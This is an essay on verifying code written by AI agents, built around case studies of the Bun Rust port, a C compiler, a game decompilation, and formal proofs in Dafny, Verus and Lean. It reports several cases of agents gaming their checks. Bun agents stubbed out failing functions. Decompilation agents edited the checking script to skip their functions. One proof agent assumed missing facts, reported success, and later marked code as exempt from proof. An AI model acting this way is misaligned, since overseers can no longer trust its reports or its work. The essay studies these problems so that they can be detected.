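Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in Rust. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor.

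No one directed the agents as they worked. A script started a new session whenever one ended, and the agents had to use test results to decide what to do next. Carlini therefore spent more effort on the tests and the environment than on anything else, and concludes that the verifier must be "nearly perfect" because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

At first, the agents worked through existing compiler test suites, including one from GCC, a widely used free compiler. Each agent could pick a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. To save time, agents could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample, so it could recognise a test it had just broken. The samples differed between agents, so together the agents covered all the tests. Late in the project,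 new features often broke old ones. Carlini then added continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on every change, and stricter rules against changes that broke existing code.

The Linux kernel was harder to divide up, because compiling it is a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the second group of files. If it failed, the harness could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. If each attempt halves the number of files that could be at fault, about ten attempts will find one miscompiled file among a thousand. This let agents work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately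 but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

This is a variation on differential testing. Two correct compilers can produce different machine code from the same file, so comparing their output directly would have been of little use. The harness only had to check whether the finished kernel ran.

### What the compiler's test results left out

The compiler reached a 99% pass rate on most of the suites, but that rate reveals little about several gaps that Carlini lists. To start on the common x86 processors, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that step. The compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a program that can run, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. A test that checks only whether Linux starts can't show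 which compiler did which part of the work.

The compiler also produces slow programs. Even with all its optimisations turned on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with all of them turned off. Carlini had made one agent responsible for efficient output, but a slow program passes a correctness test as readily as a fast one, so the agents could not detect the problem from those tests.

Carlini's compiler still can't compile some ordinary programs. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so Carlini had good reason to add real programs to the tests.

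SpecBench's held-out tests revealed another gap in a Claude-written compiler that appears to be this one. It failed about a sixth of them, mostly by accepting invalid programs. So by Carlini's own standard, the verifier was not nearly perfect, and the agents solved a slightly different problem from the one a compiler's users have.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles files and runs tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who created it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also runs on Bun. The company therefore had an interest both in the port and in how people judged it.

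The Zig version had frequent memory faults, in which it used memory it had already released, released the same memory twice, or never released it. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program can run. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it. With up to 64 agents working at once, the port took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

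This was possible because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and use Bun as any other program would, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. The programmer Simon Willison points out in a post also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that they could therefore serve as a conformance suite for the port. The suite contained 60,624 tests and made about 1.39 million assertions on one Linux system, and it made about a million assertions on Windows.

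Sumner used review as well as tests to check the code. The agents translated it file by file and kept its structure, following a written guide to how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection in the background but immediately freed the connection's memory. The code compiled without errors and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the library would go on to use the freed memory and then free it again.

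The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They added long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to treat a paragraph-long excuse as a sign that the code was wrong. Both habits stopped within a few hours.

Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted. Before merging, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. This check mattered more than usual because Bun's test runner is part of Bun, so the new program was running its own tests and a fault in the runner could have hidden faults elsewhere. At the time of the merge, Sumner was not yet confident enough to release a stable version.

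### Faults that passed a million assertions

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them in simplified form:

```text
Zig:   assert(graph.insert(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert(file) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line runs in every version of the program, but Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from the version users receive, including the part that adds the file. As a result, some web pages stopped updating properly when a developer edited them. The debug version of Bun, which programmers use while they work, still added the file, so no test of that version could have exposed the fault. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily miss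 it too.

Another fault came from a temporary value left in the translation. An agent had set a block size to 64, where the Zig program used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A third fault crashed the program on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, and a fourth displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". The suite passed despite all of these faults, evidently because the tests didn't cover the particular builds, sizes or inputs that triggered them.

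After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and started continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read formats such as JavaScript and JSON. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and looks for crashes. This one was coverage-guided, meaning it kept the inputs that reached new parts of the code and varied them further. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes. The number of runs can't be turned into a failure rate like those in the reactor example, because the inputs don't resemble real use and a fuzzer usually doesn't detect a wrong answer unless the program crashes.

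Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed apart from a slightly faster start. This is some evidence that the port works, but Claude Code is one application, and its users don't use all of Bun's features. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists promised dates for a stable release that slipped from 7 July to the middle of August, more than three months after the last stable version. The delay alone doesn't show that the port was faulty, since the team was also fixing old bugs and shrinking the program. It does show that the product still needed much more time after the agents satisfied the test suite in 11 days.

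### Andrew Kelley's objection

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the argument for merging the port contradicts the argument for making it. Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun had so many bugs that the test suite had failed to catch. Kelley asks why the same suite should catch the bugs in a million lines of new, unreviewed code. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Bun's engineering practices, so this isn't a neutral opinion either.

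Sumner's own figures support the premise. The new version fixes 128 bugs that the test suite had not detected in the last Zig version. One leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time a program used Bun to bundle a project, so after 2,000 builds the old version held 6.7 gigabytes and the new one 0.6. Bun already had many tests for memory leaks, but they did not detect this one.

Sumner's post came out the day before Kelley's but contains most of a reply to it. Two agents reviewed every line and Sumner read much of the code beside the original, so there was evidence besides the test suite. The port also only had to be no worse than the program it replaced, which is a lower standard than correctness. Where there are no tests, a faithful translation will usually keep the old behaviour, including its bugs. Many of the old bugs were memory faults, which Rust's compiler can catch without tests.

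This answers part of the objection, because it makes it likely that the port was about as reliable as the original. The 19 regressions are also few for a change of that size. But the agents that reviewed the code were copies of the model that wrote it, so they probably missed some of the same things. Rust's guarantees are also incomplete, because about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler permits operations it can't check. Kelley is right that passing every test was no evidence about behaviour the suite didn't test, and the regressions that reached users were in behaviour of that kind.

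Sumner writes that the Bun team was already fuzzing parts of Bun around the clock before the port, but Kelley says the team told the Zig developers that it was not fuzzing anything. If Kelley is right, the Zig version was tested less than Sumner suggests, and some of the improvement may come from better testing rather than from Rust.

### GitHub's rewrite in stages

GitHub used its coding agent, Copilot, to move the software that runs Copilot from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result is 800,000 lines long and argues that such a rewrite was unaffordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with both automated tests and human review. Each pull request therefore covered more than 6,000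 lines on average, which is a lot for a person to review closely.

Sumner replaced all of Bun at once, whereas GitHub replaced Copilot's software piece by piece. An interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The gradual approach takes extra work, because someone has to write temporary connections and later remove them. But it lets a team compare each new part with the one it replaces, and a fault that appears after a small change is easier to trace.

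In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) questions headlines that credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. That figure leaves out the cost of the tests and the old program, which a team starting from nothing would have to produce first.

### A game that ran before anyone had defined "correct"

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes an attempt to use AI agents to decompile a popular first-person shooter, which means reconstructing readable source code from the finished game. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). Maurice Heumann's team had the complete game as a reference but at first had no way to compare the agents' work with it.

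In the first month, three agents reconstructed code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. The reconstructed game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, so the team believed the work was good. But the code was "semantically wrong". Functions had the wrong inputs, data had the wrong layout, and the agents had invented some logic and left out other logic they considered unnecessary. Where the original read a setting directly from memory, the agents' version searched for it in a table, which took orders of magnitude longer.

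The reviewing agent could compare the new code with the original game, but Heumann's team had never defined correctness. The team also wanted the new code to be more modern and to run on other systems, so a difference from the original could be a mistake or an improvement. When an agent explained a difference in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking it against the game. Bun's reviewers read the same kind of comment, but they had instructions to distrust it, and the code also had to pass a test suite.

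The team then put modernisation aside and required the new code to match the old. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026) explains that the check compiled each reconstructed function with the game's original tools and compared the resulting bytes with those in the game. Some bytes are addresses that depend on where code is placed in memory, so for these the check tested only whether both versions referred to the same thing.

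A byte-for-byte match is much stronger evidence than a passing test. If two functions consist of the same instructions and refer to the same things, they behave the same way on every input, including those nobody would think to try. However, the check can reject code that does the same job as the original, because a compiler may turn it into different bytes. It also treats any bugs in the original as correct.

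Some agents tried to get around the check by inserting low-level instructions directly instead of writing the C++ code that should produce them, and some edited the checking script so that it would skip their functions. The team moved the check to a separate system and made it detect changes to the script. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware. The functions that were present but didn't match may be right or wrong, since the check can't distinguish a harmless difference from a harmful one. The 83% is still far more informative than the first month's 80%, which counted the functions agents had written, whether or not they were right.

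### What reports of finished projects can show

The Bun port is enough, as a single success, to show that agents can port half a million lines in under two weeks and pass every existing test, which a reader could reasonably have doubted before 2026. A single fault that escapes a check is likewise enough to show that this kind of check can miss that kind of fault. The detailed accounts of what went wrong are probably the most useful part of these reports.

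The reports can't show how often such projects succeed. Few people publish a long article about a port they abandoned, and a company that sells a coding agent has little reason to. Suppose 100 teams attempt a large port and 20 succeed. If 15 of the successful teams and two of the others write about it, 15 of the 17 reports (88%) will describe a success, although the true rate is 20%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so readers can't correct for this bias. It affects the four projects here too. Carlini reports that earlier models did worse, and Heumann is frank about a bad first month, but both wrote after they had something impressive to present.

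Fault rates have a similar problem. Bun's 19 regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust, or one for every 41,000 lines, are only the faults that someone noticed, reported and traced to the port within about two months, so the actual rate may be higher. The reports also have no comparison group, such as a team of people porting the same program under the same tests, so they don't show whether agents let more faults through than people would have.

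### Why ports and standards suit this method

In a port, the old version shows what the new one should do in nearly every case. If nobody knows how Bun should handle a strange file, someone can run the old version and see. The expected results also existed before the agent started, so they can't reflect the agent's misreading of the task. A C compiler is a new program, but developing one has many of the same advantages because the language has a published standard and other compilers already follow it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists an extremely robust test suite as one condition for repeating Sumner's rewrite, along with an engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens.

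A close port also lets reviewers match each piece of new code with an old one. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes a small experiment in which researchers took finished changes to a real program, removed one rule that the old code had enforced, and asked agents to verify the work. The agents restored the missing rule in all 36 sessions where the change had only moved code to new files, but in only 8 of 74 where it was a 2,782-line rewrite. In a smaller rewrite that kept each old rule as one recognisable new rule, they restored it in all 11 sessions. The visible correspondence probably helped, though the sessions also differed in other ways and all the code came from one company.

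Even in a port, the old behaviour is not always correct. One of Bun's tests required an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, because the Zig version ran out of space. The Rust version needed less space and could read the file, so it failed the test. Someone then had to decide which behaviour was better. Such decisions are manageable if a project changes little besides the language. Heumann's team had planned so many other changes that they could not use the original game as a reference until they dropped those plans.

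In a new product, nearly every test requires a decision of this kind. The engineers on OpenAI's Codex-written product could have an agent measure how long the service took to start, but they had to choose the 800-millisecond limit themselves. People often don't know what they want until they have used an early version, and then the tests have to change along with the product. Even a large suite can only record the agent's guesses until someone who understands the users' needs decides what a feature should do.

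Most new products have some parts that can be checked against an existing standard or reference. An agent that writes a budgeting app can test its spreadsheet export by opening the files in existing spreadsheet programs, and can check its loan calculations against a trusted library. But it can't use an existing program to check whether the app should warn people before they overspend, or how often.

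## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave unchecked

A team that has no older program to compare against can use formal verification, which means specifying in a formal language what the new program must do, then having a machine check a proof that it does. The agent delivers the program, the specification and the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the program meets the specification on every permitted input, including inputs that nobody would think to test. The same checker normally gives the same verdict on the same files, and no person has to read the proof.

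When a proof checker rejects a proof, the program may still be correct, because the proof may only be incomplete. An acceptance is more informative, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, so its usefulness depends on how well the specification describes what the program should do.

### The largest number in a list

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The author of a Dafny function can give it preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which the result must satisfy. They begin with the words `requires` and `ensures`. Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a list, and an agent delivers this:

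```dafny
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The precondition is that the list isn't empty. There is no postcondition, so Dafny accepts the function after proving only that it stops and does nothing illegal, such as reading past the end of a list.

The agent might then add the postcondition `ensures result >= 0`. This gives Dafny something to prove about the result, but 0 satisfies it, so Dafny still accepts the function even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], as in an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). The postcondition would also make Dafny reject a function that correctly returns the largest number, because that number is negative for a list such as [−2, −5].

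An adequate specification needs two postconditions:

```dafny
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
```

The first requires the result to be one of the numbers in the list, and the second requires every number in the list to be no larger than the result. For [5, 3, 7], the first alone would allow 5 and the second alone would allow 100. Together they allow only 7. Dafny now rejects the function that returns 0, so the agent has to write a real one:

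```dafny
{
  result := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant result in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= result
  {
    if nums[k] > result { result := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with `invariant` are the agent's contribution to the proof. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after each pass through it. Dafny checks that the invariants hold at the start, and that if they hold before a pass, they also hold after it. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the last invariant covers the whole list and the second postcondition follows. Dafny turns each of these steps into a logical formula and sends it to an automatic solver.

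A precondition can also make a proof worthless. If the agent wrote `requires |nums| < 0`, no list would satisfy it, and Dafny would accept any program.

### Proofs with almost nothing to prove

*Verified but Vacuous* separates three properties that people tend to combine when they call a program "verified": the verifier accepts the program, the proof is linked to a stated specification, and that specification matches what the user wanted. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. They measured the first two properties using Claude Opus 4.7 and three sets of programming exercises. They counted a proof as linked if at least one postcondition mentioned a function or condition defined in the separate specification file.

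| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, but only about 31 of those had the link. Almost 95% had no postcondition, like the first version of the largest-number function, probably because the model imitated the example in the original system's prompt. That example contains a function without postconditions and a main program that checks a few sample results. Dafny assumes those results are correct during verification and tests them only when the program runs.

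Most of the programs were nevertheless right, at least by HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all the samples passed. The proofs added little evidence of this, though someone who saw only the 99.1% figure could easily have thought otherwise.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing link does not show that a specification is empty. A postcondition such as `ensures result == 2 * x` can fully define a function without mentioning anything in another file, and it would fail their check. A link also doesn't guarantee that a specification requires much, since the postcondition could mention a condition called `MaxCorrect` that only requires a non-negative number. The 5.3% is therefore more direct evidence than the 1.9% of how little most of these proofs covered.

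The study's system rejects any component without the link. On two sets of Rust exercises, the programs it had fully verified still failed hidden tests 11.48% of the time (124 of 1,080) and 14.82% of the time (229 of 1,545). Possible causes are a weak specification, an error in translating Dafny to Rust, a fault in the code that connects the program to the tests, a wrong test, or a program that ran too slowly. The study doesn't establish how many failures each caused.

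### VeriContest and the specifications that reviewers missed

The second set of Rust exercises, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), consists of 1,006 programming-contest problems. Each has an English description, a specification and a proof for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from the description for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. Given a correct program and a correct specification, it wrote an accepted proof for 13.82%. When it had to produce all three from the description, it succeeded on 6.76%, and no other model exceeded 4%. Each model had one attempt per problem.

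The benchmark's specifications also needed correction. Experts had reviewed them for completeness, but it is hard to tell by reading a postcondition whether it excludes every wrong answer. Xie and colleagues therefore wrote a tool called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a program that can be run on test cases. Some of these test cases pair an input with a deliberately wrong answer, which a complete postcondition must reject. The tool converted 85% of the postconditions and found 60 that accepted a wrong answer.

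One of the 60 was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Testing a specification can miss errors, as any testing can, but it is far better than not testing it.

Correct programs often have faulty specifications. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 of their verified programs that had also passed VeriContest's tests and applied the benchmark's full set of checks, including those of the preconditions and postconditions. Only 535, or 41%, passed.

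### Agents now write the proofs cheaply

VeriContest's 13.82% for proofs is out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every problem in the benchmark. They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 theorems in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. An agent could submit each proof up to 40 times and read the errors, but 71% passed on the first submission and none needed more than seven. The median proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes.

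Feedback accounts for part of the difference from the earlier result. To see how much depended on Lean, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 with Verus on the 50 problems that have the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The model may have seen those published proofs in training, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems before. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, proved all ten theorems in a small sample for about 50 cents each, whereas its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none.

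Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for a company that verifies code for customers, write that they don't yet know how well these results carry over to that work. The agents in this experiment received the specification, but in customer work someone has to write it from scratch. Whole projects are also harder than contest problems. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the specifications for 43 projects with several modules each and asked for code and proofs. The best agent completed 27. Agents could also submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and while the benchmark was being built, these proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed.

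### When an agent writes the specification for a real issue

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, the top of a Matplotlib chart is cut off because the program calculates the plot's bounds from too few points. The specification requires every point to lie within the bounds and at least one point to touch each side. These are the same two postconditions as for the largest-number function, applied in four directions.

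Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the issues without a specification, as judged by the usual hidden tests. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it solved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verifier. When it received the benchmark's specification instead, it solved about 95%. Telling it only which functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so most of the gain came from the specification's content.

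That gain doesn't require a proof. A structured specification in English raised the rate to 97.8%, slightly more than the formal specifications did. The agents that wrote the benchmark's specifications had seen the human fix and the hidden tests, so the specifications may have helped mainly by settling questions the issues left open. Underspecified issues are a known problem with SWE-bench.

Three language models audited specifications that Claude had written from the issue alone, and only 56% passed. The main fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was that the specifications covered too little. A real fix often changes several functions, and Claude tended to specify some of them well and leave out the others, so a program can satisfy the whole specification without resolving the issue. Of the specifications Claude wrote while trying to fix an issue, 92% failed the audit when the fix was wrong,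 compared with 51% when it was right.

### Why no checker can confirm the user's intent

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes "conformance", whether a program satisfies its specification, from "fidelity", whether the specification matches an English request. Conformance is a mathematical question, but fidelity isn't, because the request has no exact meaning to compare the specification with. No procedure can establish fidelity, though a single example can refute it. If two people formalise the same sentence separately and their formulas give different results for some input, at least one of them has misread the sentence, and the user can be asked which result is right.

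Formalising a request can also reveal that it contradicts itself. In one of Shashank's examples, a shop wants free shipping on orders from $50, and also wants a customer's total never to fall when they add an item to the cart. A cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, but a cart worth $50 costs $50, so no program can satisfy both rules. Three language models identified the conflict and resolved it in different ways. Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and its code passed all of them. Shashank's method found the two carts that expose the conflict before anyone wrote any code.

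Across ten tasks with planted conflicts like this, the models' programs broke 33 requirements while passing their own tests. The method, which compares two separate formal readings of each request, wrongly certified three of these requirements as met. All three came from one task, where both readings and all three programs were based on the same wrong interpretation of an ambiguous phrase. Separate authors also made the same mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

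### What a correct specification leaves out

Most specifications describe a program's results but don't limit the time or memory it uses. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had agents write verified Dafny programs for contest problems, then translated the programs into Python and ran the contests' own tests on them. Of the verified programs, 32 of the 75 for easy problems passed, and only six of the 52 for medium problems.

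All 89 failures came from exceeding the time or memory limit, and none from a wrong answer. This is good evidence for the proofs, although a program that ran out of time might have given a wrong answer if it had finished. The specifications in this study came with the problems and had been through several rounds of review. The translation into Python caused part of the slowness, but agents also have a reason to write slow programs, because these are often easier to prove correct than fast ones. *P³* (2026) describes agents that met their specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially, and its remedy was to state the expected speed in the instructions.

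Security can depend on properties that the specification omits. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes code that is proved to compute the right results and never crash, but the proofs don't rule out timing leaks like the one in the Django password check.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes an error that the proofs missed because nobody had specified the requirement it broke. The agents' Ada/SPARK code passed 49,280 proof checks, but for most of it, including the program for SSH (a protocol for secure remote login), these showed only that it would not crash or misuse memory. SSH derives its encryption keys from several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. Only a test against OpenSSH, an independent program, revealed the mistake. The opening exchange succeeded because it doesn't use those keys, but the first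 encrypted message failed.

In the same project, an agent that couldn't complete some proofs told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success. After the supervisor banned this, the agent began marking code as exempt from proof. Both are forms of test gaming, but they are easier to detect than most because a simple search can find every assumption and exemption. A person still has to review the exemptions, because some are legitimate, such as those for code that uses the network.

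### The trusted base

Even a proof of the right specification depends on a trusted base, which is everything that has to be correct for the proof to apply to the program people run. This usually includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine code, the libraries and operating system, and any code the proof doesn't cover.

Verus and Dafny rely on a large solver, usually z3, and accept a program when the solver reports that no counterexample exists. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that z3 has had dozens of bugs that could make such a report wrong. Philipp had agents extend z3 to write out its reasoning, then build small, verified programs that check each step. These programs confirmed all 3,726 of z3's answers for 20 Rust packages. The work also uncovered faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Users must still trust the part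 of Verus that reads the Rust code, the compilers and the specifications.

A smaller core of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), other developers have written several independent kernels, so anyone can check a proof with more than one. This is a sensible precaution, because *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) showed that a malicious program could make the main kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1.

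A proof can also add to its own trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For one extremely distant position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault came from an option the proof used, which trusts the compiler's results, and not from the kernel. Lean shows that a proof used this option when a reader asks for a list of the proof's assumptions. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that used this option.

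### A verified compression program with two bugs

Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, so it doesn't by itself fully specify a compression program. The project has other proofs, and the program passed zlib's test suite.

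kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip for a weekend with a fuzzer, which ran it on about 106 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the program's own Lean code. Lean prevents most such faults even in programs without proofs, so this is weaker evidence for the proofs than the number of runs suggests. The agent did find two bugs outside the proofs:

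- **Archive reader:** lean-zip's code for reading ZIP files had no proofs. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several billion gigabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.
- **Lean's runtime:** every Lean program uses this supporting code, which is written in C++. When a program asked for the largest possible block of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The total exceeded the largest number the computer could store and wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program write far more than that.

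The second bug was in the trusted base, and it affected every version of Lean at the time. kirancodes compares the first bug to what happened with CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found bugs in the part without proofs but none in its verified optimisation steps.

### When a specification is worth writing

Proofs are most useful when the specification is much simpler than the program. A sorting function can be long and intricate, but its specification only has to require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. A reviewer needs to read those two conditions only once, however often agents rewrite the function. It also helps to have a published standard to base the specification on, as there is for compilers.

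Many specifications aren't much shorter than the code they describe. The median VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. Nobody has to read the proof, but at that size, reading the specification instead of the code saves little time. Most programmers also find specifications harder to read than code, and a missing condition is easy to overlook. Philipp's agents wrote a formal description of one of Verus's translation steps. It failed four of six independent reviews, even though the agents' own validation program had reported full success every time.

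Proofs can now be produced with little expert labour. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a person supervised the agents for about six hours on one encryption scheme, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. This is only one comparison, and the proof showed only that the code was free of run-time errors. The agent's code was correct for the smallest key size but wrong for the larger ones. The proof couldn't detect this mistake, but published test answers exposed it.

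A team can avoid most of the work of writing a specification by proving a weaker property. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system that takes existing fuzzing setups for open-source libraries and proves that the program stops normally, without memory faults, on every input under 64 megabytes. The proof replaces billions of random trials with a guarantee, but a library that always returned the wrong answer could still pass.

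For some requirements, nobody knows how to write a specification. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* also built a messaging program with a graphical interface. They could prove that its input form would never crash, but a person had to look at the screen to judge whether the interface was smooth and pleasant to use.
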